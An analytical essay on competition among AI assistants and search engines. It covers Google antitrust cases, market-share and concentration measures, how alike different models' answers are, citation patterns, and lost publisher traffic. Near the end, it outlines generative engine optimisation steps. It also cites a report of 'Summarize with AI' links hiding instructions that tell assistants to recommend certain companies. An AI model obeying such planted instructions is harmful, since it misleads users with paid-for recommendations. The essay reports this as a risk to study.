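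Part of the investigation resembles the shopping case more closely. Digital Watch's *Google faces renewed EU scrutiny over AI competition* reports that the Commission is also examining whether Google gives its own AI services better placement than rivals' services. In February 2026 the European Publishers Council filed a formal complaint about AI Overviews, according to PYMNTS's *Google Faces EU Antitrust Challenge From Publishers Over AI* (2026). The investigation was still open in July.

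The Commission is running a separate DMA case, opened on 13 November 2025, about how Google Search treats media publishers, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. In the United States, the online education company Chegg and *Rolling Stone*'s publisher, Penske Media, each sued Google over AI Overviews in 2025.

Publishers could refuse to supply Google, but most would lose too much traffic by doing it alone. Suppose ten recipe sites each get 100 visits a day from people searching for pancakes, and a summary above the links reduces this to 60. A site that withdraws from Google loses its remaining 60 visits, while Google goes on summarising the other nine sites' recipes. Each site therefore stays, even if all ten would be better off refusing together.

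A separate opt-out would let a site keep its link but withhold its recipe from the summary. This alone would not bring back the 40 lost visits, because Google could still summarize the nine other recipes. The opt-out would help much more for a newspaper with a story Google could not easily get elsewhere, or for a large group of sites that opted out at the same time.

Google responds to these complaints by saying that summaries improve search and that users want them. That may well be true, and it matters legally, because a company is allowed to win by offering a better product. But users can like the summaries even if Google obtains the material for them on unfair terms. A company without a dominant search engine can't threaten to remove publishers from one, so it has to offer them something else, as Apple does by paying publishers whose reporting Siri uses. If the Commission's concern is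 justified, Google has been getting similar material more cheaply because of its position in search, and its rivals can't match that advantage by building a better assistant.

Giving publishers more control could also change Google's answers. Dataiads, an advertising technology company, points out that opt-outs or licences might restrict Google's access to editorial content, which would give more weight to the remaining sources. Someone asking about rent control might then get an answer that relies less on newspapers, which want readers to visit their sites, and more on the landlords' association and the tenants' union, which are happy for Google to repeat their arguments for free.

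## Whether the market is concentrating or fragmenting

How far a company can skew its assistant's answers depends partly on how many real alternatives users have. Four layers shape an answer: the product a person uses, the language model behind it, the search index the model draws on, and the websites the answer cites. Competition can be strong in some of these layers and weak in others.

### Who uses which assistant

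OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). Google reported in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) that its Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August, and its parent company, Alphabet, gave the same figure in October. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's counts only people active in a given week, while Google's includes anyone who opened Gemini once in a month.

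Someone who asks ChatGPT ten questions every weekday and Gemini one question a month counts as one monthly user of each. In most weeks she uses only ChatGPT, and it gets all but one of the roughly 200 questions she asks in a month. ChatGPT's share of her usage is 50 percent when measured by monthly users and over 99 percent when measured by questions.

Published market shares differ for similar reasons. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports monthly user estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower. Momentic, a marketing agency, uses Similarweb's estimates of visits to seven assistants' websites. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) uses a survey of 1,999 American users to determine which assistant each relied on for most kinds of task. Statcounter (2026) counts the clicks that chatbots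 send to other websites.

| What the share is a share of | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Tech Newsday |
| Web visits, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Momentic |
| Americans' main assistant, June 2026 | 58.2% | 25.4% | 7.0% | Zou |
| Clicks to other websites, April 2026 | 76.9% | 9.0% | 2.7% | Statcounter |

ChatGPT looks weakest when measured by monthly users, because that measure counts occasional and frequent users equally. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) cites Sensor Tower estimates that the average user spends about 215 minutes a month on ChatGPT, 120 on Claude and 100 on Gemini. Multiplying these by the May user numbers gives ChatGPT roughly 71 percent of the time spent on the three, compared with 55 percent of their users.

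Counts of web visits leave out apps, which matters most for assistants that people reach inside other products. Microsoft's Copilot had 0.7 percent of visits in October, but 35 percent of Zou's respondents had used it in the past month. The web ranking omits Meta AI because it lacks the kind of separate website the ranking counts. About a fifth of Zou's respondents had used Meta AI, though fewer than 1 percent relied on it most. xAI's Grok reached 15.2 percent of the app market early this year (Fortune, 2026), when it had 3.5 percent of web visits.

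Companies can choose the comparison that suits them. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said it had six times the web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. In Similarweb's data for April, ChatGPT had only twice as many web visits as Gemini.

The trend in market concentration is clearer than its level. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 78 percent in August 2025 to 53.7 percent in May 2026. Its number of visits barely changed, but its share fell because people added visits to Gemini and Claude. Since then, Gemini's share has fallen from a peak of 28.6 percent, and ChatGPT's has recovered a little. Claude's share has risen from 2.3 to 11.7 percent in a year.

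### Google's share of search

Google handled 91 percent of searches worldwide in October 2026, according to Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026). MPG ONE's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026) shows that Google's average yearly share has stayed between 89.8 and 92.6 percent since 2010. In the United States, Search Engine Journal puts Google at 84 percent and Bing at 10.5 percent. Judging by these figures, assistants have not hurt Google's position in search.

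But the figures come from Statcounter. Search Endurance's *Search Engine Market Share For 2026* explains that Statcounter counts visits that search engines send to about 1.5 million websites carrying its tracking code. This misses searches that end without a click, and Searchlab cites an estimate that 68 percent of American Google searches ended that way in early 2026. It also misses questions that people take to ChatGPT instead of Google. Google could lose a third of its searches to assistants and still have 91 percent of the market by this measure, provided other search engines also lost a third.

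Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, cites testimony from Apple's Eddy Cue that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's searches in the United States had risen by 1.5 to 2 percent since it introduced AI Overviews.

Most rankings of AI assistants leave out Google's AI Overviews, which also answer users' questions. In a September 2026 ProMarket article, Ramzanali and Thayer report that more than 43 percent of Google searches returned an AI Overview as of May. Google handles billions of searches a day, so it probably produces AI Overviews on a scale comparable to ChatGPT, which Google estimated was receiving 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025. Counting them might make Google, rather than OpenAI, the largest supplier of AI-written answers.

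### A measure of concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which gives large companies extra weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while ten equal companies score 1,000. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal companies that would produce it, which is often easier to picture.

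Based on Similarweb's shares, the concentration score for assistants fell from about 6,040 in February 2025 to about 3,970 in October 2026, equivalent to going from 1.7 equal-sized companies to 2.5. Search is much more concentrated, with a worldwide score of about 8,200, or 1.2 equal-sized companies. However, the score for assistants is still more than double the threshold and has not fallen since April.

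The level of concentration also depends on the measure. For April, it is 3,840 by web visits and 6,070 by Statcounter's clicks. Publishers hoping for readers from chatbots face a market much closer to a single dominant company than chatbot users do.

### Using more than one assistant

It is hard to tell from market shares how many people multi-home, or use several competing services. If most people regularly checked ChatGPT's answers against Claude's, a large market share would give OpenAI less control over what they believe.

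About four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, but only 43 percent named different main assistants for different tasks, such as coding, looking up information and personal advice. Claude was the main assistant for a third of coding, nearly as much as ChatGPT, though its overall share was 7 percent.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found more multi-homing among 170 active, technically inclined users, of whom 82 percent used at least two assistants and 53 percent used at least three. Some may be looking for a better assistant, since among the 45 Claude users, those who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude.

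Zou's sample better represents ordinary users because she weighted it to match the age and education of Americans who use AI. But she recruited it from an online survey panel, and she works for Profound, a company with a commercial interest in AI search.

Neither survey shows that people ask two assistants the same question. Someone who uses Claude for code and ChatGPT for health questions uses two assistants but gets health advice from only one of them. Zou found that people used Claude more for coding than for information, and ChatGPT and Gemini more for information than for coding. Claude's growth may therefore add less competition among sources of information than its web visits suggest.

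People can change assistants quickly if they have a reason. In March 2026, after OpenAI reached an agreement with the US Department of War, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at up to about three times its average rate, according to Huang. Anthropic had declined a partnership with the Pentagon, and for five days Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT. Claude's web visits more than doubled that month and kept rising in April. ChatGPT's visits stayed within their usual range, so many people may have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. A small difference in accuracy would hardly attract as much attention as this well-publicised political dispute.

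### The models behind the products

Like Apple, some other companies build their assistants on another company's models. eylenburg's *Overview of Search, AI/LLM and Maps Providers* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the French company Mistral as having their own model families, while Copilot and Perplexity rely on other companies' models. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai lets people chat with several outside models. Counting assistants therefore overstates the number of independent developers.

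Training a model is expensive, and most of the cost doesn't depend on how many people use it. If a model hypothetically cost $1 billion to train, that would be $2 per user for a company with 500 million users and $200 per user for one with 5 million. This favours a few large developers, but so far there is still more than one because investors have funded many attempts. Mehta found that generative AI developers had plenty of capital available and that many had entered the field. As Abbott and Marar's count of 17 laboratories showed, other developers soon match a leading model.

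The market for selling models to other businesses is more concentrated. Developers sell access through an application programming interface (API) and charge for each request. Ramzanali and Thayer cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88 percent of API revenue in December 2025, with Google at 21 percent. The HHI would be at least about 2,690 no matter how Anthropic and OpenAI split the other 67 points.

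Even that understates Google's position. Google sells its models to others but also uses them in its own search engine, and that use brings in no API revenue. It is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers of computing power, and it sells cloud computing to OpenAI. The HHI is calculated as if the three companies were fully separate, but Google earns something when either of the other two does well.

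Open-weight models push the market toward fragmentation. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone can download, adapt and run it without asking permission. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of them. DeepSeek's own assistant had only 3.5 percent of web visits worldwide in October. In September it had 32 percent of visits to the seven ranked assistants in Russia and 73 percent in China, where the ranking omits larger domestic products. But a European company running a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own servers would not appear in DeepSeek's web visits or API revenue, so these figures give only a minimum for how far such models have spread.

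A newcomer that starts from an open-weight model avoids the cost of training it but must still pay for the chips and electricity to answer each question. Besanson and Celani argue that the bottleneck is moving from training models to running them quickly and reliably for large numbers of people. If they are right, open-weight models will bring in more small competitors without making it much easier to become a large one.

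### The index underneath

Very few companies run an index of the whole web. Eylenburg lists Google, Microsoft's Bing and the browser company Brave, and notes that DuckDuckGo, Startpage and Yahoo show other companies' results.

Witnesses told Judge Mehta that few companies have their own web index because of an "80-20 problem". A company with enough money can, within a few years, build an index that answers 80 percent of queries, but the rest need obscure pages that are hard to find. Query data helps a search engine find those pages, and Google has far more of it than Bing. In an analysis of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Bing in one week, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing.

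Renting a search index has also become harder. In August 2025, after three months' notice, Microsoft closed the Bing Search API, which had supplied results to thousands of applications. *The day the search API market lost half its players*, by a software developer, reports that a coding agent, the coding tool Cursor and tools connected to Claude were all sending their searches to Brave.

OpenAI has gone furthest in building an alternative. In *ChatGPT built its own search index*, Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, traced the sources of ChatGPT's search results using data that ChatGPT's servers sent to users' browsers between May and July 2026. It found that OpenAI's index, called Labrador, consists of separate indexes for news, law, medicine, shopping and other subjects. But it also found at least eight outside suppliers, at least two of which scrape Google, using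 software to copy its results pages. OpenAI was testing its own index against scraped results, most visibly in shopping.

A shared index can make a market much more concentrated than its products suggest. In an invented example, five assistants have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of users. Their HHI is

1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850,

equivalent to three and a half equal companies. Now suppose the second assistant has its own index and the other four rent the same one. At the index layer there are only two suppliers, with 70 and 30 percent, and the HHI is

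4,900 + 900 = 5,800,

or 1.7 equal companies. The product layer looks contested while the layer beneath is not. If the larger index left out a local newspaper, its reporting would be missing from the results that four of the five assistants work from, whichever one a reader chose.

The real index layer is harder to score because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often ChatGPT uses each source. The estimates here use October's web visits and assume that Gemini uses Google's index and that each of the five smaller assistants has its own, which lowers the score. If ChatGPT used only its own index, the score would be 3,970, the same as for the products. If it used only scraped Google results, Google's index would serve 81 percent of visits and the score would be about 6,760. A mixture could score lower than either, because it would divide ChatGPT's visits between two indexes.

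Copying Google's results is also less secure than renting them, since Google has a strong incentive to block the copying. If Google succeeded, OpenAI's own index would have to handle the obscure queries that Mehta's witnesses found difficult. Even separate indexes don't guarantee variety in the fourth layer, the sources, because several assistants can search different copies of the web and still cite the same few sites.

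### Whether AI has cured the search monopoly

At the liability trial in 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that investors regarded search as Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone". By 2025, when Mehta chose remedies, established companies and start-ups were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in generative AI. The US District Court for the District of Columbia later called generative AI a "formidable nascent threat" to search engines, a young competitor that might become a serious one.

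This threat led Mehta to extend the remedies to assistants, but it also made him more cautious about restricting Google. He accepted that banning default payments could open up the market. His main objections were that phone makers and browser developers would lose money, and that consumers might face higher prices or worse products as a result. AI made him more willing to risk allowing the payments, because the new AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He hoped that Google would not simply outbid them if they built a superior product, and said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

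Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* takes the argument further. The government sued Google in 2020, and by the time the court was considering remedies, AI had disrupted the company's business without the government's help. The think tank sees this as evidence of the limits of antitrust policy in fast-moving markets.

Ramzanali and Thayer dispute Mehta's view in a brief they filed in August 2026 supporting the government in the appeal. According to PPC Land, they argue that AI cannot discipline Google's search monopoly because Google is winning the AI market with money, data and placement from its search business.

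The argument about money has considerable historical support. Google set up its first deep-learning team in 2011, spent tens of millions of dollars hiring researchers, and bought the AI lab DeepMind for $650 million in 2014. In 2017 its staff invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But Google published that design, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Also, not all of Google's money came from breaking the law. It already had 80 percent of searches in 2009, and Judge Mehta found that it succeeded in later years partly because it had the best search engine.

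Their case is weaker on data. Mehta found that Google does not use click-and-query data to pre-train its basic Gemini models. Google had considered doing so but decided the benefit was not worth the cost. The data is still useful in other ways, because Google's search team trains the models further for its own purposes and Google's search records should help with grounding.

Placement is the most persuasive part of the argument where Google controls the product, since adding AI Overviews to its search results let it reach billions of people at once. DuckDuckGo's *Google Built a Monopoly on Search Defaults and Will Do It Again* adds that Google has built Gemini into Chrome, though DuckDuckGo competes with Google and would gain from tougher remedies. Ramzanali and Thayer describe the Siri deal as Google buying distribution before rivals can, but Apple is reportedly the one paying.

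They also argue that competition in a newer market does not excuse a company for unlawfully maintaining a monopoly in an older one. This legal argument doesn't depend on who wins in AI. They borrow the Federal Trade Commission's comparison to the only supermarket in town, which is still the only supermarket after it starts selling pet food and has to compete with a pet shop. Mehta did impose remedies for search, so the disagreement is about how far a possible future competitor should count against stronger remedies.

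Advertising probably offers the best evidence of whether the market is concentrating or fragmenting. Google earns its money from commercial searches, such as "running shoes", and Mehta found in 2025 that people did not commonly use assistants for these. Assistants could therefore take over a large share of questions about history or health while barely reducing Google's monopoly profits. This seems to be roughly what has happened so far. Google's revenue from search and related advertising grew by 17 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). After six weeks, OpenAI's advertising trial was bringing in money at a rate of over $100 million a year, which is a fast start but less than a thousandth of the $146 billion that Google earned from adverts in 2021.

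The price of a comparable text advert would be more informative than Google's revenue, which may be rising because Google is selling more adverts or better ones. If Google had to lower its prices to keep advertisers from moving their spending to ChatGPT, or if a phone maker turned down a higher bid from Google because a rival's assistant was better, that would support Mehta. If Google kept raising prices, or won every important placement by paying the most, Ramzanali and Thayer would have the stronger case.

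The evidence is mixed on whether Google is winning the AI assistant market through placement. Gemini's share of web visits has fallen since June even though Google can promote it in many products, but web visits exclude most of its use on phones. In Zou's survey, 77 percent of respondents had used Gemini in the past month, but only about a third of those users relied on it most, compared with about two-thirds of ChatGPT users. Placement may be better at getting people to try Gemini than at making it their main assistant.

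The European order to open Android could help show how much of Gemini's use comes from its placement on the phone and how much from people preferring it. If rivals get the same access to the phone as Gemini, and Gemini then loses users on European Android phones but not on iPhones or outside Europe, placement probably accounted for much of its use. If its share hardly changes, people either prefer it or had already formed the habit of using it.

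## Whether fewer answer engines narrow what people learn

Market shares measure which companies answer people's questions, but not what people learn from the answers. The antitrust courts did not have to determine what people learned. Either few or many companies can give similar or varied answers, so there are four possible combinations.

| Companies | Answers | Example | What one more rival would add |
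|---|---|---|---|
| One | Much alike | Everyone who asks about rent control reads the same three arguments | Perhaps a lot, if it draws on other sources |
| One | Varied | The same assistant gives landlords and tenants different arguments | A second opinion, for anyone who asks for it |
| Many | Much alike | Ten assistants with different names give the same three arguments | Almost nothing |
| Many | Varied | Each assistant picks different arguments and sources | More variety, but only for people who use several |

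Shared training data, shared search indexes and reliance on the same few sites can make rival companies' answers similar. But one company's answers can vary because users word a question differently, the model's word selection is partly random, or the assistant uses saved details about the user. If those details show that one user owns flats and another rents one, the assistant might stress different arguments about rent control in its answers to them. Each person might then hear fewer arguments they disagree with, even though the public as a whole would hear more arguments.

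### How alike different models' answers are

The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time, and concluded that the answers formed two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried a similar prompt on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers. No other group of answers was of similar size, but many less common images appeared, including a sculptor and a pickpocket. Time was also one of the least diverse of the 12 topics they tested.

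Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is to how similarity was measured. Researchers often turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treat two answers as alike if their numbers are close. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to look different. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs still passed the similarity threshold. Pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. But nobody had given people the same prompts, and if most people also compare time to a river, the models may be no more uniform than their users.

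Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, offer a better yardstick. They collected 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended questions and calculated

*N* = (*D*random − *D*inter) / (*D*random − *D*intra).

Here *D*intra is the average difference between two answers from the same model to the same question, *D*inter is the difference between answers from two models, and *D*random is the difference between answers picked at random from the whole collection. If *N* is 1, asking a different model changes the answer no more than asking the same model again. If *N* is 0, two models' answers to one question are as different as answers picked at random.

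The score was 0.91 using embeddings of whole answers, 0.81 when the researchers matched answers sentence by sentence, and 0.34 on a measure of shared wording. People's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing agreed better with the sentence-by-sentence measure than with the whole-answer measure. The models therefore made similar points in different words, so someone who consults two of them could get a false sense of confirmation.

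Different models' answers aren't clearly becoming more alike. Between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model became more alike, but answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. We also can't learn much about factual questions from these experiments. Assistants should agree on when Lincoln was born, and it does no harm if they all compare time to a river. But it would be troubling if they all left out the same thing when answering a disputed question.

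### Which sources the answers use

Assistants that search the web differ greatly in the pages they cite. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on one day in June. Of the 528 pages they cited, 96.4 percent appeared in only one engine's answers, as did 89 percent of the websites. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), the Chinese search company Baidu relied mostly on sites it owns, and its sources hardly overlapped with Google's.

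But different pages can contain the same information, as when four assistants cite four newspapers that all reprinted one Reuters story. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) therefore compared content as well as sources in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*. They put 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and to five AI search products, and used a language model to identify the main concepts in the results. The AI products covered 71 to 78 percent of the concepts, compared with 78 percent for Google's top ten links. Each AI product shared only 60 to 68 percent of its concepts with those links, so switching products changes part of what a reader sees.

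Researchers disagree about whether AI search favours big websites. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran about 12,000 real queries in 2024 and again in 2025, collecting 2.8 million results from up to 243 countries. Google's AI Overviews cited the 1,000 most popular sites more often than ordinary results did, and obscure sites less often. The text of the AI answers was also less varied than that of ordinary results in every subject category, even after the researchers had a model rewrite a sample of both in the same style.

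Kirsten and colleagues found the opposite pattern in popularity, with 34 percent of the sites in AI Overviews among the top 1,000, compared with 38 percent in ordinary results. That gap is small, and the two teams used different queries and different lists of popular sites. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search products with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI products cited fewer pages per answer, 4.3 against 10.3, but spread their citations slightly more evenly across websites. An AI product can therefore draw on more sources overall even if each answer cites fewer.

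The evidence on source quality also conflicts. Aral and colleagues found more low-credibility sources in AI Overviews than in ordinary results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that the overviews' sources were more credible. They used a numerical score instead of broad categories, and they sampled trending queries. On medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often, and government and academic health sites less often, than Google's top five results did. An average across all subjects could easily hide a weakness in one.

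### One answer in place of ten

Ten links can contradict each other, so the reader at least learns that the matter is disputed. Kirsten and colleagues selected questions that could be answered "yes", "no" or something in between. All ten of Google's links supported the same answer for only 16 percent of these questions. The researchers used only titles and snippets, so the full articles may have agreed more often. The AI products gave a plain yes or no 74 percent of the time.

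When the researchers asked the same questions again five minutes later, between 9 and 27 percent of the answers changed, depending on the product, even at the settings meant to minimise randomness. Google's AI Overview first said, correctly, that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and then said that it does. One company can therefore give varied answers, but this variation is no use to anyone, because two people who ask the same question may get opposite replies and have no reason to suspect it.

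The wording also hides disagreement. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 11,000 real queries for *Answer Bubbles*. Tentative words such as "perhaps" were 40 percent less common when a GPT model searched the web than when it answered from memory, and 60 percent less common in AI Overviews. The 40 percent figure better isolates the effect of search, because AI Overviews use a different model. Some of the drop may be justified, since searching gives the model more evidence for its answers. But Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11 percent of the 98,020 claims they sampled from AI Overviews.

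### Whether people click or check

A reader could catch many of those errors by opening the sources, but few do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, report that people in the Pew browsing study clicked a cited source on about 1 percent of pages with an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of those pages, compared with 15 percent of pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after seeing a page with a summary.

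Summaries tend to appear for simple questions, which could explain some of the gap. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers recruited 1,065 American desktop users and had a browser extension hide AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group for two weeks. On searches that would normally produce an overview, people averaged 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when the extension hid it and 0.38 when they could see it, a reduction of 38 percent. Clicks on adverts did not change. In a later ProMarket article, the researchers put the reduction in ordinary clicks at 39.8 percent.

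People who saw the overviews were no more satisfied with their searches than people who didn't. That counts against Google's claim that the summaries improve search, at least over two weeks, but it doesn't show whether either group learned more. People who want only a simple fact, such as the date of Easter, lose nothing by not clicking.

ChatGPT sends people to other websites even less often. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. The comparison is a little unfair to ChatGPT because many sessions involve tasks that require no source, such as drafting a letter.

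Aral and colleagues also review experiments on how people judge AI answers. In one pair of experiments, people using an AI search tool finished in half the time taken by people using ordinary search. They were about as accurate when the tool was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. In another, adding links made people trust an answer more, even if the links were wrong or invented. So citations may reassure people without leading them to check anything.

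### Was ranked search any better?

Ranked search offered more variety than most people used. The *Google Shopping* case showed that few of them clicked past the first page. The sources they saw there were fairly predictable. In Huang and colleagues' data, Wikipedia appeared on Google's first page for 81 percent of queries, while the GPT model with web search cited it for 49 percent and AI Overviews for 28 percent. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the top three links gained the most clicks when the overviews disappeared. Many of the visits that summaries take away would therefore have gone to sites that were already doing well.

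An assistant can also use pages that few people would have found. Kirsten and colleagues found that 27 percent of the websites AI Overviews consulted were not in Google's top 100 results for the same query. Some evidence suggests that this can change what people read. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in 2023, Bing users accessed books at a 26.3 percent higher rate. Researchers who adopted language models also cited more books and more recent, less-cited work.

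This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people used to read all ten links. But it shows greater variety in sources, not in ideas, since the AI products that Kirsten and colleagues studied covered no more concepts than Google's links did. A reader also gets less from one sentence drawn from an obscure page than from the page itself, where she might notice something she hadn't asked about.

### What lost visits could do to the supply of information

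Assistants depend on people continuing to write things for them to summarise. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a local newspaper spends €400 to report on a council meeting and earns €20 from adverts per thousand visits. A report with 25,000 visits brings in €500. If summaries cut those visits by 30 percent, the report brings in only €350, and the newspaper has a reason to stop covering the meetings. If it does, every assistant loses the same source, however many companies compete to answer questions about the council.

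Xu and colleagues found display adverts on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cite, so lost visits often mean lost income. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21 percent of its staff. But Google introduced AI Overviews only in May 2024, so they can't explain all of the decline.

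Wikipedia provides a cleaner test. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English articles with their German and French versions. AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France that year. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German ones and 4.82 percent relative to the French ones, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Other papers still quote an earlier estimate of about 15 percent. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on people who could see the summaries was probably larger than 5 percent.

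Wikipedia loses no advertising income when fewer people visit, but it may lose future editors, because some readers become editors and those who get the facts from a summary don't see the "edit" button. The study measured only visits, so it doesn't show that people edited less.

Evidence from Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums, suggests the opposite. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares Reddit's general forums, which AI Overviews can cite, with its adult forums, which they can't. After AI Overviews expanded to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments rose 12.0 percent and the number of people commenting rose 12.4 percent in the general forums relative to the adult ones. The gains were largest in forums about opinions and personal experience. Someone wondering what it is like to live in Paris may want to read the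 whole discussion, even if a summary is enough to learn the capital of France.

The extra activity in those forums largely disappeared after Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving Google. There was also no clear change in the number of new posts, as opposed to comments. Reddit is also an unusual case because, unlike most small websites, it has a data-sharing agreement with Google and AI Overviews cite it often.

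It is harder to say whether language models are concentrating visits on fewer sites. Zhang, Cui and Zhang cite one study in which people who adopted language models searched about 20 percent less and visited small sites less, and another in which they visited more distinct sites. In Shi and colleagues' data, visits from ChatGPT were spread across more sites than visits from Google, but this seems to be because different households went to different specialist sites, not because each household explored more widely.

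Shi and colleagues also found that households' ordinary searches fell by about 39 percent 20 to 30 weeks after they started using ChatGPT. If a household moved 39 of every 100 Google queries to ChatGPT, and each service's rate of outside visits stayed the same, the number of those 100 queries leading to an outside visit would fall from about 31 to 21. The real loss may be smaller, because people probably move the questions that a written answer can settle. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts, existing users' ordinary searches did not detectably change overall, though households that had searched less before did cut back.

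### One change, many answers

The number of companies matters most when something goes wrong in one of them. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2026) explains how a small adjustment can have a large effect. An assistant scores the pages it might use and passes only the highest-scoring few to the model. Suppose it keeps five, and a health agency's page on statins comes fifth. If an engineer gives slightly more weight to recent pages, the agency's page may drop to sixth. The assistant's answer would then leave the page out entirely, while the same drop in a list of links would only lose it a few clicks.

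If one assistant handles 60 percent of questions about statins, a mistake in its rules for answering them affects all of those questions at once. If ten companies with equal shares used separate rules, the same mistake at one company would affect 10 percent, and people who used another assistant might notice the discrepancy. Competition can therefore limit the damage from an error even if it usually adds little variety. It offers less protection if the competitors all rent the same index and the error is in that index.

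Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews answered 1 percent of Covid queries in late 2024 and 66 percent in 2025. They link the increase to President Trump's January 2025 order against government pressure on platforms. But they collected data only in the autumn of 2024 and from late August 2025, so they can't show when the increase happened, and Google may have become more confident in its technology. Whatever the reason, one company made an unannounced change to how people in many countries got medical information.

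Outsiders try to influence answers too. Website owners have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search. The equivalent for assistants is generative engine optimisation, or writing content so that assistants will retrieve and repeat it. In Wen and colleagues' account, a firm selling office chairs might proceed as follows:

1. It uses a language model to list the many ways people ask for a good chair.
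2. It writes text that closely matches those questions, so that the assistant retrieves it.
3. It adds statistics, comparisons or praise that encourage the model to recommend its chair.
4. It spreads the text across its own site and places that assistants often cite, such as Reddit.
5. It keeps asking the assistants about chairs and adjusts the text according to what they cite.

This can be harmless, or even useful if it leads the firm to publish accurate measurements, but it can also involve invented statistics and fake reviews. Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report that "Summarize with AI" links contained hidden instructions for assistants to recommend particular companies. Labels on adverts don't help when the model has incorporated a paid-for review into its own recommendation.

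When one assistant dominates the market, manipulators have a single target. Manipulation is harder when several assistants draw on different sources, because text that gets into ChatGPT's answers may never reach Perplexity's. The low overlap in citations therefore offers some protection, even where the answers are similar.

### What nobody has measured

Most audits of AI search remove personalisation. Xu and colleagues used a fresh browser profile for every query, and Zhang, Ye and colleagues turned off ChatGPT's memory. This makes the results easier to compare, but it leaves out one of the main ways a single company's answers could vary. Researchers could have volunteers with long chat histories ask their own assistants the same questions. If landlords and tenants got the same arguments about rent control, the worry about personalisation would look exaggerated.

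Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people know more, or hold more varied views, where more companies supply the answers. Aral and colleagues found that France had no AI Overviews in 2025, although most other countries did. Comparing what French people and their neighbours knew before and after the summaries arrived could show how the summaries affect people's knowledge, but not how an additional competitor would affect it.

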